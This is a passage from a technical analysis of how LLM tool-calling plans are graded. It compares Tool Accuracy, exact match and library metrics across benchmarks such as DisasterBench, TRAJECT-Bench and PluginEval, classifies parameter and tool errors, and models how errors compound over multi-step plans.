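- **Chain-of-thought** asks the model to reason in writing before it gives the plan.
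- **Tree-of-thought** has the model write several candidates and vote on which to keep.
- **Reasoning via planning (RAP)** breaks the task into sub-questions and searches over possible answers to them, which takes roughly 50 to 200 model calls per task.
- **ReAct** alternates between thoughts, actions and observations.

Each row of the table covers 3,262 plans (14 models × 233 tasks). The last two columns follow from the published scores.

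| Method | Tool Accuracy | Exact match | Gap in points | Share of right-tool plans that were fully right | Share of failed plans that had the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 53.1% | 44.9% | 8.2 | 85% | 15% |
| Chain-of-thought | 58.1% | 51.4% | 6.7 | 89% | 14% |
| Tree-of-thought | 55.9% | 46.9% | 9.0 | 84% | 17% |
| RAP | 49.1% | 41.2% | 7.9 | 84% | 14% |
| ReAct | 61.1% | 54.3% | 6.8 | 89% | 15% |

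Under direct prompting, for example, 1,731 plans had the right tools throughout, but only 1,465 of them passed exact match. Someone who looks only at Tool Accuracy would miss the other 266, which are about 15% of the 1,797 plans that failed.

The other 85% of failed plans also fail on Tool Accuracy, because they have a wrong tool, a wrong number of steps or a wrong step number. Tool Accuracy is therefore a fair first approximation to plan correctness on this benchmark, though it overstates it somewhat.

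Chen and colleagues note that the gap is smallest for chain-of-thought and ReAct, and suggest that written reasoning helps a model keep its parameters and links consistent. The evidence for this is thin. Without Llama-3.3-70B, the difference between direct prompting and chain-of-thought shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.5. The prompts also differ in how many worked examples they include. Direct prompting has none, chain-of-thought has two, and ReAct has four, one of which is the three-tool flood chain. Examples of finished plans may help a model fill in the fields better, whether or not it reasons first.

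### One gap, very different models

Llama-3.3-70B with direct prompting had the largest gap, with a Tool Accuracy of 60.94% and an exact match of 38.63%. Only 90 of its 142 plans with the right tools (63%) were fully correct. Gemini's best run had a Tool Accuracy of 82.40% and an exact match of 73.39%, and 171 of its 192 plans with the right tools (89%) were fully correct. With 233 tasks, the 95% range is about 17 to 28 points for Llama's gap and 5 to 13 for Gemini's, so the difference between the two gaps is unlikely to be due to chance.

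A gap in percentage points is a poor way to compare a strong model with a weak one, though. Averaged over the five methods, Gemini's gap is 9.3 points and Ministral-3B's is 9.7. Chen and colleagues cite this pair as evidence that the gap doesn't depend much on how capable a model is. But Ministral-3B chose the right tools far less often, so it had far fewer chances to get the rest of the plan wrong:

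| All five methods together | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Ministral-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with the right tools | 938 of 1,165 | 325 of 1,165 |
| Fully right plans | 830 | 212 |
| Gap in points | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Chance that a plan with the right tools is fully right | 88% | 65% |
| Share of failed plans that had the right tools | 32% | 12% |

When the plan had the right tools, Ministral-3B still went wrong about three times as often as Gemini. The last row matters more for testing a strong model, because it shows that nearly a third of Gemini's failures had the right tools throughout, compared with about an eighth of Ministral-3B's. If newer models keep getting better at choosing tools, I expect Tool Accuracy to miss a growing share of their failures.

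Tool Accuracy can also hide differences between models. With direct prompting, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4 chose the right tools in 142, 141 and 140 tasks. But Llama wrote only 90 fully correct plans, while the other two wrote 126 each.

The same problem affects the choice of prompt. Switching Llama from direct prompting to chain-of-thought raised its Tool Accuracy by 6 points and its exact match by 20, so a developer who tracked only Tool Accuracy would have missed most of the benefit. For Ministral-3B, switching from chain-of-thought to tree-of-thought produced 26 more plans with the right tools but 5 fewer correct plans. The drop could be chance, but the better tool choice clearly didn't lead to more correct plans.

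### How wide the gap could be

The definitions allow a gap of up to 100 points between tool accuracy and plan correctness. A program with no language model reaches that limit when given the true tool sequence, and another, given only the first and last tools and the number of steps, has a gap of 51. The gap for language models stays near 8 points because models that can work out which tools a task needs can usually fill in the inputs as well.

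A small gap, or even a gap of zero, doesn't necessarily mean that the plans are good. A program that picks tools at random has no gap because it scores 0% on both measures. Llama-3.3-70B has both the largest gap in the results and the smallest, which is 3.0 points with RAP. With that method, it chose the right tools in only 74 tasks and wrote 67 correct plans, and its exact match was 10 points lower than with direct prompting.

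### Looser tool scores overstate more

Tool Accuracy is stricter about extra calls than many graders are. Under direct prompting in DisasterBench, 13% of the failed plans, or about 234, reproduced the whole reference plan and then added unnecessary steps, like the padded flood plan. A score that checked only whether the needed tools appeared in the right order would accept both these plans and the 266 that had the right tools but some other error. It would exceed exact match by at least 15 points, compared with 8 for Tool Accuracy. Some of the padded plans would still give the user the right result, so part of this difference reflects DisasterBench's rule against unnecessary calls.

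The results that Ma and colleagues published in 2024 show the effect on a longer series of scores. The models are now of historical interest, but few benchmarks have graded the same plans in so many ways. The 882 tasks need one to three tools each, and the models wrote their plans all at once:

| What the score counts, out of 100 | GPT-4 | Gemini-pro | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that run without an error | 97.73 | 77.32 | 75.74 |
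| Tool-F1 | 88.46 | 69.38 | 66.79 |
| F1 over links between tools | 78.80 | 54.98 | 55.72 |
| Plans with the right tools in the right order | 70.63 | 41.84 | 45.80 |
| The same, with values that match or imply the reference text | about 43 | about 24 | about 28 |
| The same, with identical values | about 15 | about 8 | about 10 |

GPT-4's scores range from very high to very low depending on the metric. Running without an error is the weakest evidence that a plan is good. At least 27% of GPT-4's plans ran without an error but used a different tool sequence from the reference.

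Tool-F1 was 18 points higher than the share of correct tool sequences for GPT-4 and 28 points higher for Gemini-pro. It therefore understated GPT-4's lead over Gemini-pro, which was 19 points on Tool-F1 but 29 points on whole sequences. Tool-F1 also ranked Gemini-pro above Mixtral, even though Mixtral got more whole sequences right.

The bottom row has the opposite fault. Ma and colleagues also ran plans and compared their outputs with those of the reference plans, on 210 tasks whose outputs were good and repeatable. GPT-4's average similarity score was 60.51 out of 100. Partly similar outputs receive partial credit, so this doesn't mean 61% of the outputs were right. On a separate selection of 85 tasks, people judged about 70% of GPT-4's outputs correct, with a margin of about 6 points.

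Both selections favour tasks on which the tools work well, so these figures may be too high for the whole benchmark. Even so, the 15% from requiring identical values is almost certainly far too low. The share of correct plans probably lies between the 43% that passed the looser comparison of values and the 71% that had the right tools in order. The ordered-tool score therefore probably overstated correctness by between almost nothing and about 28 points, and 28 points would be larger than the gap of any language model in DisasterBench. A gap measured against identical values, 56 points here, mostly reflects the many ways to word a prompt.

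### TRAJECT-Bench: the same tools, asked for in two ways

How much a loose tool score overstates plan correctness also depends on how clearly the user asks. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,228 working tools from ten fields, such as travel, finance and music, and 5,670 requests that mostly need between three and ten calls. In parallel tasks the calls are independent, while in sequential tasks each call feeds the next. Every parallel task comes in a simple version, which spells out what the user needs, and a hard version, which only hints at it. For example, the user might ask for hotels sorted by review score in the simple version and hotels "with good record" in the hard one.

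The benchmark's "exact match" compares tool names and ignores parameters, so it is closer to Tool Accuracy than to exact match in DisasterBench. "Inclusion" is the share of the needed tools that the model called, which is the recall component of tool-F1. "Usage" checks the parameters. A language model judges whether the final answer is right.

These are averages over the ten models that He and colleagues tested, with all the tools from the relevant field in the prompt:

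| Score | Simple parallel | Sequential | Hard parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 81% | 77% | 62% |
| "Exact match" (tool names only) | 79% | 73% | 31% |
| Usage | 80% | 74% | 72% |
| Right final answer | 84% | 74% | 41% |

On simple requests, the tool scores barely differ. On hard requests, inclusion is twice as high as the share of tasks with exactly the right tools, and 21 points above the share of right answers. Claude 3.7, the weakest model on hard requests, had an inclusion score of 55%, but it named exactly the right tools in 14% of tasks and gave the right answer in 25%. Testing only with clearly worded requests would not reveal these gaps.

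The stricter tool score instead understates how often models succeed, since they gave right answers more often than they named exactly the right tools. Claude 4 answered 91% of the simple requests correctly and had the right set of tools in 85%, so in at least 6% its answer was right although its tools differed from the reference. He et al. point out that models can sometimes answer from what they already know, even after calling the wrong tools. A harmless extra call would have the same effect.

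Usage looks surprisingly high on hard requests, at 72%, more than twice the share of tasks with the right tools. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), a study of how agents can learn from past tasks, explains that usage is scored only when the model has picked a right tool, so missed calls can't lower it. For Claude 4 on hard requests, multiplying usage by inclusion (0.794 × 0.668) suggests that about 53% of the needed calls had both the right tool and the right parameters.

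A further test by He and colleagues shows that a conditional score can fall only slightly when tool selection gets much worse. They gave Claude 4 only the 20 tools whose descriptions best matched the request, instead of all the tools from a field. On hard requests, these 20 often didn't include the tools it needed, and the share of tasks with exactly the right tools fell from 45% to about 3%. Usage, the conditional score, fell only from 79% to about 67%.

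### When the agent can try again

These models mostly got one attempt at their calls. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* put GPT-5.5, a newer model, on the hard parallel tasks under conditions closer to those of a working agent. It had to search for tools before it could call them, and a call with a wrong tool or wrong parameters returned a message asking it to reconsider. Over 720 attempts without any memory of earlier tasks, the results were:

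- It found 75.2% of the needed tools through search.
- It called 68.0% of them.
- It made 66.0% of the needed calls with the right parameters.
- It gave the right final answer in 68.1% of the tasks.

Here the usage score counts every needed call, including those the agent never made, so the 2-point difference between calling a tool and using it correctly is a real measure of the gap. The gap is small because the agent could correct itself, but this took extra calls. Only 50.5% of its calls matched a needed call, and the rest were wrong or redundant.

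The set-up also gives the agent more feedback than many real tools would. It rejects every call whose required parameters differ from the reference, so the agent always learns that something is wrong. A flood model given the wrong rainfall data might return no warning, and the agent would have no reason to try again.

### What "tool correctness" means in a testing library

Developers often take such scores from a software library. By default, DeepEval's *Tool Correctness* metric compares only tool names, ignoring inputs, outputs and the order of the calls. The documented formula divides the number of correct tools by the number of tools called, and a test passes at 0.5 or above.

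| Flood plan | DeepEval's default score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted | 1 | pass |
| Mislabelled | 1 | pass |
| Wrong-tool | 2/3 | pass |
| Padded | 3/4 | pass |

All four faulty plans pass, and a plan that called the right three tools in reverse order would too. A plan that stopped after the rainfall forecast would also get full marks, since the one tool it called was correct.

By default, DeepEval's score is less strict than Tool Accuracy, although its name suggests that it measures more. Developers can make it stricter by having it compare inputs and outputs, take order into account, require identical lists of calls, or give 0 to anything short of a perfect score. DeepEval also offers a separate score for arguments, which a language model judges without a reference.

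Other libraries use similar names for different rules. In its standard mode, Mastra's *tool call accuracy* is 1 if the agent called the expected tool, whatever else it did. If the developer supplies an expected order, the flexible setting accepts extra calls between the expected ones, while the strict setting rejects them. The padded flood plan would score 1 under the flexible setting and 0 under the strict one, although both results would appear as "tool call accuracy".

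## Why plans with the right tools still fail

A plan can name every tool a task needs and still pass one of them the wrong data, leave out an input, or be impossible to parse. How often each type of error is counted depends on the benchmark and on the order in which the grader checks for errors.

### Six causes

The simplest cause of these failures is a wrong value. In one example from *BioTool* (2026), a dataset of calls to biomedical tools, the model uses BLAST, a program that searches for similar biological sequences. The task needs the option "tblastn", which compares a protein with translated DNA or RNA, but the model writes "blastp", which compares it with other proteins. Both options exist, so the call looks correct. Wrong values contributed to failures on 28.9% of the test set for GPT-5.1, 10.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8.2% for Claude 4.5. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*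 (2026), a study of whether a model's internal activity reveals faulty calls, also found that most of its models, which had either a single tool or several to choose one from, consistently produced wrong values.

A call can also lack a parameter. The database Redis has a `set` tool that stores a value and can take an expiry time. In test scenarios from *Agent Seer*, the generated calls often had the right key and value but no expiry time, although the scenario implied that the data should be temporary. Missing required parameters are easier to notice because the tool usually rejects the call. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), a benchmark with unfamiliar tools, MiniMax-M2 made an average of 13.4 calls per task with missing required parameters at difficulty 20. This count includes repeats of the same incomplete call.

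Albayaydh and colleagues report that when a user leaves out information a tool needs, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it, so the plan contains a wrong parameter.

Misread dates are common enough to warrant a separate error category. If a user asks for the rainfall on 12 June and the model requests 12 to 14 June, the judge in PluginEval, a Chinese benchmark of tool calls, rejects the call because a range with different endpoints isn't equivalent to a single date.

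A wrong upstream output means a step takes its input from the wrong place, as in the misrouted flood plan. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis*, describe hotel searches that return a `hotel_id`, which a later call needs to look up the rooms. The search takes a different code, `dest_id`, for the destination. A model that passed `dest_id` to the room lookup would call the right tools in the right order, but the lookup would return no rooms.

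A plan with a missing or extra step fails Tool Accuracy but passes many looser tool scores. For example, a flood plan that omits the converter sends the raw forecast to the flood model, even though both tools it uses belong in the correct plan.

The last cause is broken formatting, since one missing bracket can make a correct plan unreadable. This problem varies a lot between models. In AgentEscapeBench, GPT-5 repeatedly wrote calls in the wrong format at difficulties 5 to 15, while the other models almost never did.

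### How DisasterBench finds the first mistake

Many failed plans contain several mistakes. To give each plan one label, Chen and colleagues look for its first point of failure, the earliest step at which it departs from the reference plan. Their program works in this order:

1. **Read the output.** If there is none, the label is "empty output". If it isn't a JSON list, the label is "format error".
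2. **Compare the plans step by step,** up to the end of the shorter one. Within each step, the program checks five things and stops at the first mismatch:
   - the step number (a mismatch is a "parameter error");
   - the tool ("tool mismatch");
   - the inputs and outputs ("parameter error");
   - the dependency ("dependency error");
   - the outputs taken from the earlier step ("dependency content error").
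3. **Compare the lengths,** but only if every step so far matches. A plan that is too short gets the label "early stop", and one that is too long gets "hallucinated extra steps".

Chen and colleagues then sort the labels into three groups: tool mismatches, "parameter binding" (parameter and dependency errors), and "structural errors" (the labels from the first and third stages).

The misrouted flood plan has a parameter error at step 2, the mislabelled plan a dependency error, the wrong-tool plan a tool mismatch, and the padded plan an extra step. These labels are sensible, but they depend on where the mistake occurs. If the padded plan's unnecessary call came first, the program would find an unexpected tool at step 0 and report a tool mismatch. It would also report a tool mismatch for the plan without the converter, because the flood-depth tool appears at step 1 instead of step 2.

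The structural group therefore contains only plans that are correct until one of the two lists ends, plus the few that the program can't read. A missing or extra call earlier in a plan usually counts as a tool mismatch. Chen and colleagues take tool mismatches as a sign that models struggle to tell similar tools apart, but some must be plans with missing or extra calls, and the published totals don't separate the two.

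The first mistake in a plan doesn't necessarily cause the later ones. If a model reads the wrong radar file at step 0 and wrongly picks the traffic tool at step 2, correcting the file name won't fix the tool choice. Chen and colleagues call the first point of failure a likely root cause, an inference that is safest when later steps depend on the faulty one.

### The results over 8,523 failures

The 14 models and five prompting methods produced 8,523 failed plans. The first error was a tool mismatch in 48.8% of them, a parameter-binding error in 35.8% and a structural error in 15.4%.

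| Method | Failed plans | Tool mismatch | Parameter binding | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1,797 | 50.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 1,584 | 54.6% | 31.7% | 13.7% |
| Tree-of-thought | 1,733 | 52.3% | 31.0% | 16.7% |
| RAP | 1,918 | 32.2% | 50.1% | 17.7% |
| ReAct | 1,491 | 58.2% | 28.7% | 13.1% |

Some of the tools are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues used a text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers, to measure how similar the tools' descriptions are. The average pair scored 0.35, where 1 means identical, but the forest and urban anomaly detectors scored 0.80. Those two detectors appear in 49 and 55 of the 233 tasks, so mixing them up can affect a large part of the benchmark.

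Structural errors are mostly extra steps, except under RAP, the method that searches over answers to sub-questions. Plans stopped early in 11.1% of RAP's failures, compared with 1% to 2% for the other methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't judge unfinished plans reliably, so the search ends too soon. The results for individual models only partly fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2, which did well with direct prompting, accounts for 70 of RAP's roughly 213 early stops, and the three small Ministral models had more trouble with extra steps than with early stops.

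### Parameter errors in plans that also have wrong tools

The share of failures in which the model chose the right tools but filled in their parameters badly is much smaller than the 35.8% reported for "parameter binding".

Every failed plan with the right tools falls into the parameter-binding group, because its step numbers, tools and length all match and only the other fields can be wrong. But the group also includes plans whose first error is in a parameter and that have a wrong tool or the wrong length later. Under direct prompting, the group has about 622 plans, and only 266 of them had the right tools throughout. The other 356 or so also failed Tool Accuracy.

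Across all five methods, the published scores imply that 1,256 failed plans had the right tools, which is about 41% of the parameter-binding group and 15% of all failures. For RAP, the count is only 259 of about 961, so its high share of parameter errors is weak evidence that its plans had the right tools and needed only better inputs.

The label also means different things for different models:

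| Model and method | Plans whose first mistake is a "parameter error" | Failed plans with the right tools | Parameter-error plans that also fail Tool Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tree-of-thought | 26 | 21 | at least 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct prompting | 72 | 52 | at least 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, RAP | 99 | 7 | at least 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1, RAP | 104 | 8 | at least 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chain-of-thought | 114 | 12 | at least 102 |
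| Ministral-8B, RAP | 140 | 14 | at least 126 |

For Gemini, most plans labeled "parameter errors" fail only on parameters. In the last four rows, nearly all plans with this label also fail on tools or step numbers. A developer who saw only the labels might try to improve how these models fill in parameters, but would gain little if the same plans also had the wrong tools.

Dependency errors are undercounted. They come first in at most 1.7% of failures under any method, but only because the program checks a step's input first, and a wrong link normally shows up there. Most wrong links are therefore labeled as parameter errors and cannot be counted from the labels.

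### The DeepSeek-V3.2 case

DeepSeek-V3.2's exact match fell to 36.05% with chain-of-thought and recovered when a setting forced it to write valid JSON. Parameter errors rose from 32.7% of its failures with direct prompting to 76.5% with chain-of-thought. Chen and colleagues call this conflict between free reasoning and a strict format "instruction clash".

Two other results make that explanation less convincing. ReAct also asks for written reasoning before the plan, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 61.80% with it and made only 24 parameter errors, so written reasoning alone doesn't cause the collapse. The chain-of-thought plans were also valid JSON, since none of the 1,584 failures across all models under that method was a format error. Forcing valid JSON must therefore have helped in some other way.

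Step numbering is one possible cause, since a plan that counts from 1 instead of 0 gets the label "parameter error" at its first step and also fails Tool Accuracy. With the JSON setting, the number of correct plans rose from 84 to 145. If most of the failed plans had a wrong input in one place and a wrong tool in another, changing the output setting would be unlikely to fix both so often. A single mistake repeated in every step, such as a shifted count, would be easier to fix.

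Numbering is still only a possible cause. The JSON setting doesn't normally control what numbers a model writes, and the model wrote new plans in the rerun, so it may have chosen different tools. Such settings also usually require the whole reply to be JSON, which leaves little room for free reasoning. If this one did, the rerun removed the reasoning that the prompt asked for, and the recovery would also fit Chen and colleagues' explanation.

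The other large groups of parameter errors in the table come from RAP, which assembles its final plan from partial plans. A model that continued the numbering from an earlier partial plan would produce the same pattern, though no published result shows that this happened. Renumbering the failed plans from 0, updating their links to match, and regrading them would show whether numbering caused the errors in each of these runs.

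### Missed calls and misread dates in PluginEval

Results differ on benchmarks with other tasks and graders. In PluginEval, Xu and colleagues report missed calls and parameter errors as shares of the 2,500 requests that need a tool, and spurious calls as a share of the 500 requests designed to trigger a call the model shouldn't make.

| Model | Missed calls | Parameter errors | Misread dates | Missing parameters | Other wrong values | Spurious calls |
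|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 18.5% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 5.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 17.4% | 9.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 18.8% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 24.3% | 20.9% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 24.2% |

Parameter errors include wrong dates, missing parameters and other wrong values. Their rate is similar for all five models, while the rate of missed calls ranges from 14% to 34%. Whether tools or parameters look like the bigger problem therefore depends mainly on how many calls a model misses. GPT-5.4 has twice as many missed calls as parameter errors, while Claude Opus 4.6 has more parameter errors than missed calls.

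Misread dates make up about half the parameter errors for every model. This may be partly because the judge is instructed to treat time ranges strictly, though it accepts aliases, different formats and equivalent numbers. Even so, the pattern is consistent enough to act on. A developer whose tools take dates could test them separately, or use ordinary code to work out phrases such as "next Friday".

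Xu and colleagues also had three people check a sample of the judge's labels. All three confirmed all 50 missed calls and all 50 spurious calls, but they confirmed only 93, 92 and 88 of the 100 parameter errors. The true rates of parameter errors may be about a tenth lower than the table shows. After such a correction, Claude Opus 4.6 would still have more parameter errors than missed calls, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the table puts at 18.8% parameter errors and 18.3% missed calls, would have fewer.

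Harder requests increase both parameter errors and missed calls. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of easy requests from 40% to 60%, Claude's parameter errors fell from 18.5% to 9.3% and its missed calls from 14.0% to 8.3%. Parameter errors were still more common than missed calls.

### Agent Seer, where parameters dominate

*Agent Seer* provides the strongest evidence that parameters are the main problem. Its judge gave full marks for tool choice in 77% of 391 records, but for arguments in only 42%. The most common argument fault was a wrong value, with 223 records, while wrong parameter names accounted for only 11. The argument fault counts add up to 360, but only about 227 records had imperfect arguments, so some records must be counted more than once. This implies that wrong values were the worst fault, or tied for the worst, in nearly all of the 227.

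Wrong values were also the most common fault, by a factor of four to five, when the judge came from another company's model family, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one judge.

But in these records, one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the tools' specifications and writes both the request and the calls that should answer it. It can write a request to suit the tools it has already picked, which makes tool choice easier than it would be for an agent answering someone else's request. The 77% and 42% measure how well the model writes test cases, and they may be a poor guide to how often an agent would fail on users' tasks.

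The tools for Git, a program that tracks versions of files, had the lowest argument score of the seven tool sets, and their parameters suggest why values go wrong. Each tool has 11.2 parameters on average, and 95% of these are optional. Seven of the tools share a parameter called `ref`, which means the starting point in one, the version to compare with in another, and the object to display in a third. Across 222 individual tools, those with more parameters tended to score lower, but the correlation was weak (−0.29), so the number of parameters explains only a small part of the differences.

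### ToolWeaver, where the wrong tool dominates

Fang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *ToolWeaver*. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3-8B, to choose among 46,985 tools by writing the chosen tool's short code. They then labelled the first error in each failed attempt. That error was choosing the wrong tool in 71% of failures on tasks that need a single tool, and in 95% on the hardest tasks, which combine tools from different categories. Wrong parameters were the first error in 10% to 20% of failures on simpler tasks and 4.9% on the hardest.

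Fang and colleagues check the number of steps first, then the tool, and only then the parameters. They call the low 4.9% figure artificial because the model rarely gets past the tool check on hard tasks, so the figure doesn't mean that the model handles parameters better on those tasks.

The share of wrong tools may be too high, because a choice counts as wrong if its code differs from the reference, and a library of 47,000 tools has many near-duplicates. For example, "BMI Calculator v2" and "BMI v2" are body-mass calculators that differ mainly in the units they accept, so either would work for some requests. Fang and colleagues don't report how many of the tools counted as wrong would have worked.

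### Why the studies disagree

The number of tools explains part of the difference. A small model has many more chances to pick the wrong tool from 47,000 than from the 14 to 64 in each of Agent Seer's specifications. Albayaydh and colleagues also report that failure rates on earlier benchmarks generally rose as tool sets grew larger and more varied. But size can't be the whole explanation, because tool mismatches are still the most common failure on DisasterBench, which has only 26 tools, fewer than PluginEval's 63. DisasterBench's tools overlap by design.

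The tasks also differ in how hard the values are to work out. DisasterBench requests include the input file names, so the model can copy them, and most other inputs are placeholders in a fixed format. A travel booking needs dates, places and codes from earlier results. On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of such bookings, Cheng and colleagues found that wrong parameter values made up as much as 78.8% of the errors for one model, Qwen2.5-72B. This finding is compatible with the DisasterBench result.

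The order of checks would matter even if everyone graded the same plans. Suppose a flood plan has three faults: step 0 reads the wrong radar file, step 2 uses the traffic tool instead of the flood-depth tool, and an unnecessary step 3 follows. Going by their published rules, the benchmarks would label it as follows:

| Benchmark | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DisasterBench | parameter error | the wrong file comes first in the plan |
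| ToolWeaver's failure analysis | redundant process | the number of steps comes first in the checks |
| PluginEval | missed call | the flood-depth tool is absent |
| ToolMATH | wrong tool and wrong value | a plan can have several labels |

*ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of long mathematical tasks, lets people assign more than one of seven labels to the same failed attempt. The shares of failures with each label can then add up to more than 100%, but developers can also see which faults tend to occur together. With only one label per plan, they can't see this, so they can't tell how many plans would pass if the model stopped making one kind of mistake.

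## How errors accumulate over the steps of a plan

Under exact match, a plan with one wrong step scores 0, the same as a plan with five. The number of failed plans therefore depends on both how many steps are wrong and how those steps are spread across plans.

### From step accuracy to exact match

Suppose a model writes N plans of n steps each and gets a share s of all the steps right in every field. It has then made N × n × (1 − s) wrong steps. If each of them falls in a different plan, a share n(1 − s) of the plans fail. If they fill whole plans, n at a time, the share is only 1 − s. Exact match has to lie between these extremes:

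1 − n(1 − s) ≤ EM ≤ s

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is 0. For example, with s = 0.9 and n = 5, 100 plans contain 500 steps, of which 50 are wrong. Exact match is 0.5 if those 50 steps are spread over 50 plans and 0.9 if they all fall in 10. The ranking of the invented models X and Y depended on the score used. X had the lowest exact match that its step score allows, and Y had the highest.

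The limits assume that every plan has the right length. The padded flood plan gets all three reference steps right and still fails, so a model that often adds steps can fall below the lower limit.

A single estimate requires the further assumption that every step has the same chance s of being right, regardless of the other steps. The chance that all n steps are right is then sⁿ. For s = 0.9 and n = 5, this product rule gives 0.59.

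| Step accuracy | Steps | Lowest possible EM | EM with independent errors | Highest possible EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the product rule to calculate the plan length at which a model's success rate falls to one half. This length is ln(0.5) / ln(s), where s is the accuracy of each step. It is about 7 steps for an accuracy of 0.9, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999, so a gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy can make plans ten times as long feasible. In one of their tests, models looked up numbers and added them, and GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Under the product rule, that requires an error rate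 of about 1 in 10,000 steps.

### Errors that come in clusters

Real errors are rarely independent, partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model has a step accuracy of 1 on half of its five-step tasks and 0.8 on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 0.9, but its exact match is (1 + 0.8⁵) / 2 = 0.66 instead of 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, therefore advise multiplying step accuracies within each task before averaging over tasks.

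The same clustering appears when a model repeats a task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results for GPT-4o on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where it succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If the attempts were independent, all eight would succeed only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸), so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

Errors also cluster because one mistake leads to the next. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that produce a faulty intermediate table and then reuse it as if it were correct. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a long run. It reports that such runs typically go wrong at a single step and that this mistake affects every later step.

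When mistakes spread like this, the product rule needs each step's accuracy given that all earlier steps were right. Suppose that accuracy is 90%, and every step after a mistake is wrong. Then 0.9⁵ = 59% of five-step plans are fully right. The share of right steps over all plans is (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁵) / 5 = 74%, and using 0.74 in the rule would predict an exact match of only 22%.

The chance that a task's plan is right is exactly the product of the accuracies at each step, if each accuracy is measured only on cases where all earlier steps were right. This is true even if errors aren't independent.

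### Results by plan length in DisasterBench

In DisasterBench, exact match falls steeply with plan length under all five prompting methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the strongest model, drops from near-perfect on single-step tasks to between 53% and 61% on four-step tasks, depending on the method. Chen and colleagues found that the methods differ less on longer plans, and they suggest that accumulated errors eventually outweigh the benefits of any one method.

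The product rule alone doesn't account for Gemini's fall. A model that got 97% of steps right would complete 89% of four-step plans, and a result of 53% to 61% implies only about 85% to 88% per step. The steps of longer plans are probably harder individually, because the model has to work out how to divide the request and link the steps correctly, which a single-step plan doesn't require.

Peng and colleagues propose separating such effects by testing an agent on each stage of a task from a correct starting point, multiplying the success rates, and comparing the product with the agent's success rate on the whole task. In their example, an agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time would be expected to make all four 41% of the time. If it manages only 10%, failures on the individual stages don't fully explain the result. They calculate the difference as ln(0.41 / 0.10) = 1.41 and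 call it the horizon residual. It measures the size of the shortfall but doesn't identify the cause. DisasterBench doesn't include such a test of single stages, so it is impossible to tell from its results how much of the fall comes from harder steps and how much from earlier mistakes.

Its results also provide almost no evidence about long plans, because only three of the 233 tasks have five or more steps (one each with five, six and nine). The average task has 2.53 steps, so at most about 70 tasks can have four. Each of Gemini's scores on four-step tasks therefore has a standard error of at least 6 points, and the spread from 53% to 61% could easily be chance.

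### Correct history and own history

Researchers can measure how much earlier mistakes harm later steps by testing the same step twice, once after a correct history and once after the model's own previous calls. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, did this with artificial tools. Each tool takes a whole number x and returns the remainder of a × x + b after division by a fixed number, and the model never sees the constants a and b. The number each tool returns is the input to the next call, and whether it is odd or even determines which tool comes next. A call is correct if both the tool and the input match the reference.

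In the correct-history condition, the researchers recorded the model's call but then continued with the reference call and its result. In the own-history condition, the model continued from its own calls. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, averaged over all steps in tasks of each length:

| Steps in the task | Right after a correct history | Right after the model's own history | Share of accuracy lost |
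|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 39% |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 69% |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 68% |

The first column of results falls by only about a fifth, which Noorain and colleagues attribute to the growing amount of text. The second falls by three quarters. Another small model, ALLaM-2-7B, lost 68% of its accuracy on six-step tasks. Much of the loss comes from the scoring rule, although these models appear to perform much worse after a mistake.

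### Why exact match hides recovery

Suppose the current number is 17, and the rule for odd numbers requires tool B, which would return 4,052. The model wrongly calls tool A and gets 81,330. Since this is even, the rule now requires tool A with the input 81,330. If the model makes this call, it follows the rule but gets no credit, because the reference call has the input 4,052. The model was never given that number and can't compute it without tool B's hidden constants.

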